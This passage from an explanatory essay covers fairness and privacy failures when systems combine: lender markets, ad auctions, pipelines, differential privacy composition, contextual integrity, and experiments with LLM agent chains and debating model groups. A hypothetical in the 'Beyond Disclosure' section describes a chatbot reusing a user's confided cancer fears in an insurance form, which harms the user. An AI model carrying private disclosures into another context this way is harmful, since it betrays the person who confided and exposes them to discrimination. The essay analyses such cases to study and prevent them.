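Pr(accepted | *a*, *z*) = Pr(accepted | *a*′, *z*).

Equal opportunity is a common type of group fairness. In lending, it requires that, among applicants who would repay a loan, the same share in each group get an offer. Group fairness is much more practical than individual fairness because an auditor can test it without deciding how similar any two people are.

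### When one success is enough

A mortgage applicant needs only one lender to agree. Suppose Ana and Ben are 0.1 apart, and each of several independent lenders gives Ana a 10% chance of an offer and Ben a 20% chance. Each lender is individually fair. With five lenders, Ana's chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and Ben's is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 26.

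| Lenders | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 17 |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 |
| 6 | 47% | 74% | 27 |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 24 |
| 22 | 90% | 99% | 9 |

The gap closes again once there are enough lenders for almost everyone to succeed somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento therefore expect more trouble with loans and college admissions, where people usually make fewer than ten applications, than with advertising, where the same decision recurs many times. They also found that if a set of classifiers is fair as a whole and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of at least one success, adding another fair classifier that accepts everyone with at least 50% probability keeps the set fair. For example, if two people have 50% and 60% chances at each of two lenders, their chances of getting at least one loan are 75% and 84%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to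 9.

The number of applications also matters. If Ben has an equally qualified twin who can afford to apply to only one lender, the twin has a 20% chance of getting a loan and Ben has a 67% chance, a difference that no lender could discover from its own records.

In *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, Mossé (2023) objects to measuring unfairness by the difference between two people's chances. A limit of one percentage point would let a lender give one person a 1% chance of an offer and a similar person none. After 100 such lenders, their chances of at least one offer would be 63% and zero. Mossé prefers to limit the ratio between two people's chances, and proved that the ratio of their chances of at least one success never exceeds the largest ratio at any single classifier. Ben's chance is twice Ana's at each lender but only 1.64 times hers across all five, so by this measure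 the five lenders together are fairer than any one of them.

However, the ratio of their chances of failure rises. Ana is 1.125 times as likely as Ben to be refused by one lender, but 1.8 times as likely to end up with no loan (59% against 33%). This ratio seems more relevant if the harm comes from having nothing, as it does with ambulances. The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions when a person needs every application to succeed. If Ana and Ben each need two approvals, their chances are 1% and 4%, so the difference falls from 10 points to 3 while the ratio rises from 2 to 4.

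### When decisions compete for one person

Suppose a web page has space for one advertisement. Carla and Dev are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids half of the time to show each of them its advertisement. A grocery company bids for Carla 80% of the time, because she is a new mother and buys more, and for Dev 20% of the time. When both companies bid, the grocery company wins. Carla then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and Dev with probability 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The employer treats them identically, and the grocery company has a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

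Changing the rule for ties does not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks where some people are partly similar, and any tie-breaking rule, there are individually fair classifiers that become unfair when they compete. To gauge the size of the effect, they simulated 100 students whom a university could invite to either a free pizza lunch or a seminar held at the same time. When the lunch always took priority, about 20% of pairs of students broke the fairness limit for the seminar, by about 7 points on average. When ties were settled by coin flip, violations appeared for both events.

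Their remedy is to choose the task at random first, with the same odds for everyone, and then run only that task's classifier. If a fair coin decides the task, Carla and Dev would each see the job advertisement 25% of the time. However, the space would be empty more often. Between them, Carla and Dev would see one advertisement on average instead of 1.5.

### Why pipelines can be arbitrarily unfair

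Five lenders that each keep to a limit of 10 points can produce a combined gap of at most 50 points. A pipeline, in which one system selects a group of people and another decides what happens to them, has no comparable limit. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) proved in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that a pipeline of just two fair stages can be arbitrarily unfair.

In their example, a company divides 20 equally good applicants into two fixed teams of ten and tosses a coin to decide which team to hire. Everyone has a 50% chance, so hiring is fair. A manager later promotes everyone if the company hired the first team and no one if it hired the second. Promotion is fair within the team because all its members are treated the same. Yet a member of the first team, if hired, is certain to be promoted, while an equally good member of the second is certain not to be. The fairness rule for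 hiring limits only differences in the chance of being hired, and the rule for promotion compares only people hired together. Members of different teams are never hired together, so neither rule compares their promotions.

This can happen with good intentions. Suppose a company struggles to keep minority staff, so it groups its most talented minority employees together for mutual support and spreads talented majority employees across other teams. If it promotes one person per team, the talented minority employees compete with one another, while the talented majority employees have little competition. The company could instead make each talented minority employee the only strong member of a team, but if it based bonuses on a team's average performance, those employees would receive smaller bonuses.

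Dwork and colleagues found that simple audits of average team quality or average score miss such problems. A similar problem could arise in the city. The ambulance service decides which calls get an ambulance at once, and the signals then decide which of those ambulances get green lights. Suppose the signals switch off priority whenever more than three ambulances are out, to keep other traffic moving. If southern calls tend to come in bursts, for instance at the end of factory shifts, southern ambulances will lose priority more often. An auditor of the signals would still find that they treat all ambulances on the road at the same moment alike.

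Fairness in a pipeline therefore requires some dependence between the designs of its stages, but different owners can design them. The owner of the second stage can promise to limit how much a person's treatment depends on the rest of the group. For example, if one person replaced another in a group, the newcomer's score would differ from the replaced person's by no more than the distance between the two people. Dwork and colleagues give selection methods for the first stage that are fair in combination with any second stage that keeps this promise. Choosing between two fixed teams is not one of these methods, because equally good applicants never have the same chance of the same teammates. The promise is a contract in the sense used for safety, and the second owner can change its policy freely as long as it keeps the promise.

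### Group measures that mislead

When two systems combine, a group measure can indicate unfairness even though differences between individuals have shrunk. Suppose a lender accepts everyone in one group with probability 75%. In another group, it accepts half with certainty and half with probability 50%, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, the average chances of at least one acceptance become 93.75% and 87.5%. Parity fails, although no two people's chances have moved further apart. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as a technicality, which seems too dismissive because people in the second group are now, on average, twice as likely to be rejected both times.

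The opposite error is more serious. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. A grocery company always outbids the employer to advertise to new mothers. The employer's advertisement reaches half of the men and half of the other 60 women, so it reaches 50 men and 30 women. The employer notices the gap and raises its bids for women until it reaches 50 of the 60. It now reaches equal numbers of men and women, but still no new mothers. The employer may not be able to find out why, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who has children.

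Dwork and Ilvento give a similar example in which a hospital advertises cancer screening to older people and checks that equal shares of each race see the ad. A grocery company outbids the hospital for ad space shown to women, so older women miss the screening ad. The check still passes because the shares by race remain equal. A more detailed check would help only if the hospital knew which groups its competitors were targeting.

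### Unfair parts in a fair whole

A school holds football trials before orchestra auditions, and anyone who joins the football team cannot join the orchestra. Suppose two students are equally musical. The athletic one has a 50% chance of joining the football team, and so reaches the auditions half the time. The other reaches them 90% of the time. If the orchestra gives every student who auditions a 60% chance of a place, the athletic student's overall chance of joining the orchestra is 30% and the other student's is 54%.

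Dwork and Ilvento proved that the orchestra can correct this on its own if it knows how likely each student is to turn up. It considers the less athletic student only 5/9 of the time, which reduces that student's overall chance to 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.6, or 30%. It can then raise everyone's acceptance rate to fill its places. An auditor who watched only the auditions would see equally musical students accepted at rates of 60% and 33% depending on their athletic ability, and would probably call the orchestra unfair.

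An auditor who examines only one system can therefore flag bias when the combined result is fair, or miss it when the combined result is unfair. For example, the ambulance service might send vehicles to the south sooner because the signals there are slower, and a bias audit of dispatch alone would flag this. Such a correction is fair only while the other system stays the same. If the transport department fitted new signals in the south and the ambulance service didn't find out, the earlier dispatch would cause unfairness. The orchestra's adjustment would do the same if the football coach started choosing students by lot.

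### Fair lenders in an unfair market

Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, extended equal opportunity from one lender to a market. They call a market fair if the same share of creditworthy borrowers in each group gets at least one offer. They found two ways fair lenders can produce an unfair market.

Lenders' mistakes may overlap more for one group than for another. Suppose two lenders each have enough data on long-term residents to train their own software, but not enough on recent arrivals, so both buy the same program from a third company to assess them. Each lender wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, and so satisfies equal opportunity. If the lenders' mistakes about long-term residents are independent, 1% of creditworthy residents get no offer from either lender. Their mistakes about recent arrivals are identical, so 10%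 of creditworthy arrivals get no offer.

The market gap is therefore 9 points. In general, if both lenders wrongly refuse a share β of creditworthy applicants, it is

β(1 − β) × |ρ₀ − ρ₁|,

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between the lenders' decisions about creditworthy applicants in each group. This is the covariance term from the formula for correlated failure, but here it differs between groups. Adding lenders makes the gap larger. With five, almost every creditworthy long-term resident gets an offer, but 10% of creditworthy arrivals still get none. The arrivals are no worse off than before, but all the benefit of competition goes to the other group.

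Fewer people in one group may also be able to use both lenders. Suppose the two lenders' mistakes are independent in both groups, but half of recent arrivals can use only one lender. Then 5.5% of creditworthy arrivals get no offer, compared with 1% of long-term residents.

Making one lender fairer can make the market less fair. Suppose one lender serves everyone, and it approves all creditworthy new arrivals but refuses 20% of creditworthy long-term residents. A second lender serves only long-term residents and makes no mistakes, so every creditworthy person gets an offer from at least one lender. A regulator then requires the first lender to satisfy equal opportunity, and the cheapest way to comply may be to refuse 20% of creditworthy new arrivals as well. No other lender serves them, so the gap between the two groups across the market rises from zero to 20 percentage points.

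In another of their examples, the gap between groups grows without harming anyone. Both lenders use the same program for one group and refuse the same 10% of its creditworthy members. In the other group, each lender refuses 20% of creditworthy members, but only 10% are refused by both, so the market is fair. If each lender corrects its own disparity by independently accepting half of the second group's rejected applicants, only 2.5% of that group's creditworthy members get no offer. The market is now less fair by the definition, but the second group is better off and the first is no worse off. A regulator should therefore look at each group's outcomes as well as the gap.

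Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often adjustment backfires on about 890,000 loans from the American company Lending Club. They trained simple programs for two imaginary lenders and adjusted them for fairness. With 300 training examples, the market gap grew in more than 70% of runs when both lenders served everyone. With 100,000 examples, it grew in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the lenders differed. When one lender served only some borrowers, the effect disappeared with 100,000 examples. The data did not include race or sex, so the two groups were people with and without mortgages. The gaps were sometimes tiny, rising in one run from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The experiments make the effect plausible for lenders with little data, but audits of deployed systems would have to establish how often it matters in practice.

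### Who decides what is similar and what is equitable

All the results on individual fairness assume that somebody has supplied a measure of how similar people are. Dwork and colleagues describe it as capturing society's best understanding of who is similar to whom, and Dwork and Ilvento say the need for such a measure is the main practical barrier to using the definition. The choice of measure can also easily hide a decision about what counts as fair. The five lenders fail because Ana and Ben are 0.1 apart. If the lenders had put them 0.3 apart, the same offers would count as fair.

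Combining systems also raises the question of which fairness measure to apply to the whole. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten equally able students. Two can pay for themselves, and the financial aid office funds each of the ten with the same probability. Each office can argue that it is fair, but the two students with money can always attend, while the other eight can attend only if they receive aid. In the city, the ambulance service might compare people by medical need and the electricity company by how much power they use. A fair measure for the combined system might be neither of these, and no organisation is responsible for choosing it.

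Even an agreed measure of fairness would not guarantee equity. For example, a lender that refuses everyone satisfies both individual and group fairness. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) argues that formal criteria are insufficient, partly because people also judge whether outcomes follow norms such as equity, equality or need, and whether they received an adequate explanation. These norms can conflict, since equality might give each district the same number of ambulances while need might give more to a district with older residents.

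The same lending decisions can also favour either group, depending on how much borrowers value a second offer. In the market with shared software, Gradwohl and colleagues at first assume that a second loan offer is worth nothing to someone who already has one. If two offers are worth exactly twice as much as one, the gap between the groups disappears. If they are worth more than that, perhaps because the borrower can bargain, recent arrivals do better, since they tend to get either two offers or none.

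Averages also allow good treatment of some members of a group to offset bad treatment of others. If one group's members each have a 50% chance, and another's are split equally between 90% and 10%, both groups average 50%. Mossé suggests using the geometric mean, which would be 50% for the first group and 30% for the second. This would reveal the inequality within the second group, but somebody would still have to decide whether it was justified.

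### Fair combination without a coordinator

To keep Ana's and Ben's overall chances within 10 points of each other, each of the five lenders would have to reduce Ben's chance from 20% to about 13%. Each would need to know how many other lenders there were and what they were doing, and recalculate whenever another opened. A lender that did this alone would turn away good customers and barely change Ben's overall chance. Competition law might also prevent rivals from agreeing on such a policy.

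The other constructions require different amounts of cooperation. Choosing between tasks at random requires no coordination when the owners build their classifiers, but a platform has to make the draw, and the city has no platform above its four organisations. The orchestra needs information about the football team's selections. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that classifiers could come with a description of the conditions they are designed for, but warn that sharing this information may seriously harm privacy. Mossé's result for ratios requires the least cooperation, since each owner can limit its own ratios without telling the others anything, but it protects people only against large ratios in their chances of success.

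A monitor can replace some of the missing information. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes a "shield" that tracks a running measure of fairness and steers decisions to keep it within a target range. The shield can work without knowing the probabilities behind the decisions, and if those probabilities change, for example after retraining, it still gives guarantees, though weaker ones. It resembles runtime assurance for safety. In the city, the main difficulty would be getting the authority to change decisions. For example, a residents' group could calculate the gap in ambulance times every day, but it could not change a traffic signal or move a taxi.

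Dwork and Ilvento are more optimistic about repairing unfairness. A free school lunch removes the unfairness of some children having no lunch money, whatever caused it. Similarly, the ambulance service could station more vehicles in the south without asking the other three organisations. This would be fairer to future callers but would not help anyone who had already died waiting.

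## Mathematical results on privacy in combined systems

A city can station more ambulances in a neglected district, but it cannot take back published information, so it helps to work out the combined effect of several releases in advance. Mathematicians can do this for one kind of release by adding up a measure of the privacy lost through each one. The addition is simple, but it requires the figure for every release, and nobody in the invented city knows them all.

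### Anonymised tables that identify people together

Deleting names does not make a table anonymous, because a postcode, sex and date of birth can be enough to find a person in a public register. A common remedy is *k*-anonymity, which blurs such details until each person shares them with at least *k* − 1 others in the table. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) studies what happens when several organisations each use *k*-anonymity without knowing about the others.

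In their example, two hospitals in one city publish tables of discharged patients. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives and that she recently went to both hospitals. Four patients in the first table match her, and their conditions are AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections. Six patients in the second match her, and theirs are AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS is on both lists, so the employer learns her diagnosis. An assessor examining either table alone would have found that it met the standard.

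Ganta and colleagues tested this attack on two census databases. They drew two samples from each database, with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately with *k* = 5, and compared the lists of possible occupations for each shared person. The attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of these people in the first database and about 60% in the second. It narrowed the choice to four occupations or fewer for more than 60% in the first and about 95% in the second.

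Larger groups gave better protection. Stricter rules requiring each group to contain a variety of occupations also helped, but considerable leakage remained because two varied lists can still share only one occupation. The experiment assumes the attacker can tell which group a person is in. For one blurring method, a simple guess was right about 70% of the time. Researchers have also re-identified people in real published data.

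### Differential privacy

Blurred tables leak because they still contain exact facts about small groups. Differential privacy instead requires some randomness in whatever an organisation publishes. A method *M* of producing results is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

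In words, changing one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε. If ε is 0, the data have no effect on the results, which are then useless. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. A looser version adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare results that break the limit.

Suppose the ambulance service publishes the number of calls from a street, and one resident can change that number by at most one. The service can meet the definition of ε-differential privacy by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published number would be wrong by about 10 on average, which hardly matters in a count for a whole city but makes the count for a short street useless.

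The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, even if they have another organisation's badly anonymised table. As Ganta and colleagues explain, someone who sees the results will draw almost the same conclusions about Alice whether or not her data were included. However, people can still draw conclusions about Alice from general patterns. If the figures show that most people on her street have called an ambulance, a neighbour may guess that she has too, even if the service left her data out.

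### Adding up the losses

Under the basic composition theorem, the values of ε add up. If Alice's data contribute to 100 releases, each with ε = 0.1, the total is 10. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) confirms that a smaller total is valid in general only if the probability of failure is allowed to rise.

The advanced composition theorem, which *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) credits to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, accepts a small extra failure probability δ in return for a lower total. For *k* releases, each with the same ε, the total is

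√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) × ε + *k*ε(*e*^ε − 1).

With *k* = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, so the total is about 5.9. The total is lower because the losses partly cancel out. Some releases make it look more likely that Alice is in the data, and others make it look less likely. The second term covers the average shift towards the correct answer, and the first covers chance variation above that average.

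To see what these totals mean, suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's records are in the data.

| Releases | Total ε | Largest change in a result's probability | The neighbour's 50% could rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 100, basic theorem | 10 | About 22,000 times | 99.995% |
| 100, advanced theorem | 5.85 | About 350 times | 99.7% |

In the last row, the results also have a chance of up to 1 in 100,000 of exceeding the limit. If a result had a one-in-a-million chance without Alice's data, adding her data could raise that chance to as much as 1 in 45 under the basic total, or about 1 in 2,800 under the advanced one. Both totals are upper limits, and most attackers would learn much less. Still, neither total would reassure Alice, even though each of the 100 releases is very private by itself.

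With these settings, the basic theorem gives a lower total than the advanced theorem for up to 28 releases. In a comparison in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), the advanced theorem's total was about 30–40% above the best possible figure. The same gap would put the best total for this example between 4.2 and 4.5.

The theorems also imply that a shared budget could make the city's counts much less accurate. Suppose the four organisations each publish one count a week, or 208 a year in total, and share the yearly budget of ε = 1. Under the basic theorem, each count gets an ε of 1/208, so its noise averages about 208. Under the advanced theorem, with the same δ as before, the noise averages about 72. In a district with 70 emergency calls a week, either amount of noise would hide almost all the information in the weekly count.

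### Why the sum fails between organisations

The city's first difficulty is that nobody manages the shared privacy budget. If each organisation uses the whole ε = 1 itself, the total is 4, and probabilities can change by a factor of up to about 55 instead of 2.7. None of them would notice, because they do not tell one another about their releases.

The second difficulty is that many systems use no formal method. If three organisations keep their total to 0.75 and the taxi company publishes exact trips without names, the four together have no finite total. The other three organisations' guarantees still hold for their own releases, but Alice's privacy then depends on what somebody can work out from the trips.

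Each organisation could instead have its own privacy budget and a contract that forbids sharing results. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes this arrangement, but calls a single global budget safer because its guarantee depends only on mathematics. It also warns that many independent groups would often use up a reasonable global budget very quickly.

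Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Big Bird* that separate budgets can fail even if nobody shares anything. One reason is that one organisation's results can affect another's data. Suppose the ambulance service publishes noisy counts of calls by street, the transport department lengthens green phases where the counts are high, and taxis move to those streets. The taxi company then publishes noisy trip counts and deducts from its budget only for its passengers' data. Its counts also contain some information about the emergency calls, which its budget does not cover. In the worst case, this extra privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of other organisations.

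The other reason is that a refusal can reveal information. Suppose the organisations keep separate budgets but add a common cap as a safeguard. Several of them first ask a question that uses little of the budget, and ask one that uses much more only if the first result is high. The cap is then reached sooner when the true figure is high, so the next organisation to be refused learns something about that figure. Tholoniat and colleagues found that separate budgets are sound if each organisation uses entirely separate data and no common cap ever blocks a question. They think these conditions almost certainly cannot be met in practice.

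A single privacy budget shared by all the organisations avoids both problems because it already includes the privacy loss from the other organisations' results. The organisations also do not have to coordinate the order of their answers, because Lyu (2022) proved in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* that an attacker gains nothing by switching back and forth between private systems that run independently.

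### Proposals for a shared account

Tholoniat and colleagues keep the privacy budget on the user's device. Their design is for a proposed web standard for measuring whether people who see an advertisement later buy the product. The browser stores a record of advertisements and purchases, and subtracts each encrypted report's privacy loss from the budget before sending the report. When the budget runs out, the browser sends empty reports. An aggregation service combines the reports and adds noise.

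Sharing a budget also lets an attacker use up what others need. With a limit of 0.5 for each website and 4 overall, an attacker with eight fake websites could use up a visitor's whole budget in a single visit, leaving nothing for honest advertisers. The design therefore limits how much of the budget each site can use and how many new sites can draw on it after one action by the user. These limits keep the measurements useful but do not add privacy. The draft standard has adopted the design.

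This is the most complete solution to the problem of divided ownership, but it works because all the data pass through the browser. A resident's phone could keep a similar account for taxi trips, but not for a street camera, an electricity meter or an emergency call that a neighbour makes on the resident's behalf.

*Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) describes another proposal, the "Epsilon Registry" suggested by Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, in which organisations would publish their privacy settings so that others could learn from them and put pressure on careless organisations. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) examines a registry of this kind that includes how each organisation adds up its privacy losses. With a registry, the city's organisations would learn about one another's releases, which they do not know about now. Somebody would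 still have to calculate each resident's total privacy loss and have the power to refuse the next release. *DPolicy* (2025) manages the running total across many releases, but only within one organisation, which already has the power to refuse them.

Organisations could also avoid the need to coordinate by making every release extremely private. If a person's data went into 10,000 releases over a lifetime, each would need an ε of about 0.0012 to keep the total ε to 1, even if the guarantee were allowed a tiny probability of failure. Each count would then be off by about 800 on average, which a national statistics office could tolerate but would be too much for a city's ambulance service.

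### AI agents that work in sequence

Differential privacy suits statistics about many people. It is harder to apply when AI agents pass messages about one case, such as when one agent summarises an emergency call, a second ranks it and a third chooses the vehicle. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) analysed such chains using mutual information, which measures how much, on average, seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

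Each agent *i* in their model has a secret *S*ᵢ, such as a private instruction or a confidential record, and produces an output *O*ᵢ. The local limit is that the mutual information between *O*ᵢ and *S*ᵢ is at most εᵢ (a different quantity from the ε of differential privacy). They assume that the secrets are independent of one another, and that an agent learns about earlier secrets only through the message it receives. The attacker sees only the final output. For *N* agents, they prove that this output reveals at most

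2^(*N*−1) ε₁ + 2^(*N*−2) ε₂ + … + ε_*N*

about all the secrets together. With five agents and a local limit of 0.1 each, this comes to 3.1. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage is amplified along the chain, and that early agents matter most.

However, the doubling comes from the method of proof, and the same assumptions support a much lower limit. The final output can reveal at most ε_*N* about the last agent's secret, plus no more about the earlier secrets than was in the message the last agent received, which was its only source of information about them. The same argument applies to that message, and so on back to the first agent. The total therefore cannot exceed the sum of the local limits, which is 0.5 for the five agents. The chain can leak more than any one agent's limit allows, but under these assumptions the leakage cannot grow exponentially.

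Asif and Amiri propose training the agents to leak less. During training, a second neural network estimates the mutual information between outputs and secrets by learning to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. The training penalizes the agents for high estimates as well as for wrong answers. Asif and Amiri tested this on chains of two to five fairly small language models that answered medical and financial questions. The table gives their results for the largest model on the medical questions.

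| Agents | Training | Average leakage per agent | Attacks that failed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 42% | 95% |
| 2 | With the penalty | 0.06 | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | Ordinary | 1.05 | 21% | 87% |
| 5 | With the penalty | 0.14 | 70% | 81% |

The penalty clearly worked, though it reduced correct answers by about six percentage points. The rise from 0.49 to 1.05 is weaker evidence of amplification. It averages what each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret, and does not measure what the final output reveals about all the agents' secrets. The longer chains also included agents with different jobs, which may simply have leaked more. In another test, protecting only the early agents left substantial leakage, which fits the plain sum better than the doubling. Experiments with interacting agents can test leakage across a whole system more directly.

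Mutual information is also a weaker guarantee than differential privacy. Because it is an average, an agent could fully reveal one in every thousand patients' diagnoses and still score close to zero. It can also miss what an attacker learns by combining sources. If an agent adds a random number to a secret code, the result alone may reveal nothing about the code, but anyone who knows the random number can subtract it. The remedy also requires training all the agents together. A single company could do that, but the city's four organisations would have to give one another access to their models and secrets.

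### Contextual integrity

The mathematical approaches measure how much information is disclosed, but they cannot determine whether the recipient should have received it. When a man calls an ambulance, the crew needs his exact address, and adding noise to it could kill him. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where what is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. *Position* (2025) gives a similar example of a patient telling the emergency services about a sensitive condition in confidence.

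*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) lists the five things that a norm in contextual integrity must specify: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may flow. For instance, a family doctor may send a patient's medical record to a specialist if the patient asks for a referral. Sending the same record to the patient's employer would be a violation. Contextual integrity can also be violated when information fails to flow, such as when a patient cannot talk to a doctor about their health.

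Differential privacy has no equivalent of these judgements. Benthall and Cummings point out that it gives no guidance on how large ε should be, how to divide the privacy budget between analyses, or whether to use it in a given setting. The electricity company could use differentially private statistics to find districts with many sick residents and raise prices there. The residents would have good reason to object, even if the company stayed within its privacy budget.

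Contextual integrity has the opposite weakness, because it cannot add up flows. Both of Alice's hospitals might have followed the norms for publishing medical data. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) acknowledge that appropriate flows can lead to inappropriate ones when somebody draws clever inferences. They reply that regulators can restrict any of the five elements, including what recipients may do with the information. They also warn against assuming that AI can infer everything from everything. In one study they criticise, researchers inferred how a phone's owner was walking from the phone's movements, and then inferred emotions from the walking, so errors could build up at each step.

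This reply is reasonable when regulators know who the recipients are, but it would not have helped Alice, because anyone can read a published table. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) adds that a theory based on norms cannot condemn a harmful practice that has become normal. Engelmann and Nissenbaum can answer that a norm is legitimate only if it serves the purposes of its setting. That makes the theory more demanding, but people can disagree about those purposes.

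*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) uses contextual integrity to define a harm that arises only when several steps combine. Each step must be lawful by itself and necessary for the harm. Together, the steps must carry information out of its original setting, against that setting's norms and with a real effect on the person. In the paper's example, the law allows a cancer survivor not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot, which has stored the earlier conversation, drafts answers that mention hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk.

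Neither company had all the information, and a review of either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong. A privacy budget would not have helped, because the form is about one named person and contains no statistics. The example is hypothetical, and KC and colleagues accept that a lawyer might argue that the chatbot's step was already unlawful. Real cases can be similar, as when General Motors' data on its customers' driving reached insurers through data brokers.

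### Using the two approaches together

Benthall and Cummings propose adding a sixth element to each norm, a technical description of how the information is protected. A norm could then allow the ambulance service to publish weekly counts only with ε = 0.01. *PIMENTO* (2026) turns written norms into rules about which parts of a database a user may query, then adds noise to the answers. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) applies contextual integrity to AI agents. Before an agent sends anything, it must label the planned flow with the five elements and simulate what the recipient could deduce from it. The simulation addresses inference directly, but the agent has to guess what the recipient already knows, and the city's organisations know little about one another's data.

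The two approaches could also ease the conflict between the city's privacy budget and an investigation of its slow ambulances. Noise would hide a two-minute delay, so the investigator needs exact records. Contextual integrity could justify sharing them if the investigator were independent, received only the records of the journeys in question and were banned from using them for anything else. The investigator would then add noise to the findings before publishing them, and count the privacy loss against the shared budget. The four organisations would first have to agree on an investigator.

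## Experiments with interacting AI agents

In a laboratory, researchers can test AI systems alone, have them work together on the same tasks, and compare the results. Someone investigating a real failure, such as a slow ambulance response, might find the cause from exact records but could not rerun the event with one system changed. Mathematical results show that a system can be unsound even when each of its parts is sound, and experiments can measure how often this happens and how large the effect is. Most recent experiments use agents built on language models because these are easy to rearrange. One research team controls all of the agents, which makes the comparisons cleaner but leaves out the effects of different organisations owning different systems.

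### Bias in groups that debate

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had language models debate whether a person in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year (the Adult Income data) and whether a German bank customer was a high credit risk (the German Credit data). From ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the team formed 12 groups of three for the income question and 8 for the credit question. Each group discussed one person at a time until all three models agreed or five rounds had passed. In one version, every model saw the answers already given, and in the other, each model first wrote its own draft. The team defined bias as the gap between men and women on some measure, such as accuracy.

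Combining models into a group sometimes widened the accuracy gap and sometimes narrowed it. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points alone, and 13.3 or 13.6 points as a group, depending on the version. The members of another group had gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points alone, and 9.2 or 7.7 points together. The table gives the full distribution of changes between each member's gap and its group's gap.

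| Gap between men and women in | Income: median change | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Credit: median change | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3% | +38% | +129% | −8% | +45% | +131% |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | −80% | +63% | +127% | −80% | +69% | +135% |
| False positive rate | −12% | +221% | +656% | −16% | +238% | +666% |
| Both rates added together | −29% | +41% | +65% | −28% | +43% | +61% |
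| Precision | +6% | +418% | +921% | +10% | +170% | +414% |
| F1 (combines precision and true positive rate) | −21% | +142% | +215% | −27% | +100% | +141% |

In the typical comparison, the group was less biased than the member on every measure except precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. The gap in equal opportunity typically fell by 80%. Madigan and colleagues call the reductions in bias modest, which is right for accuracy but not for equal opportunity.

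The largest increases look worse than they are, because a small gap can easily grow by a large percentage. As a group, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a precision gap of 25.6 points, which is about eleven times Grok 4's own gap of 2.3 points but slightly smaller than Claude's 27.7. There are also only 72 comparisons on the income data (12 groups, two versions and three members), so the 99th percentile reflects little more than the most extreme one.

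Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from the bias of its members, so each group needs its own test. The advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that discussion caused the changes, because voting alone can change a gap in accuracy. Suppose three models are each right about 90% of men and 80% of women, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the group is right about 97% of men and 90% of women, and the gap falls from 10 points to about 8. If they all make the same mistakes about women but independent mistakes about men, the group is still right about 80% of women, and the gap rises to 17 points. A better baseline would be a vote among the three models' separate answers.

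The models working alone were told not to give reasons, while those in a group had to give them, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning. The income test covered only 488 people. If a third of them were women, three changed answers about women could account for a rise from 11.5 to 13.3 points.

### Planted bias

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the bias themselves. Their agents predicted which school students would fail a final exam, using records of 395 students of mathematics and 649 students of Portuguese. They tested five models and three arrangements of agents. In the simplest, one agent made the prediction. In the second, another agent first explained the patterns in the data. The third added a conventional statistical predictor and a judge agent that decided when the predictor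 and the language model disagreed.

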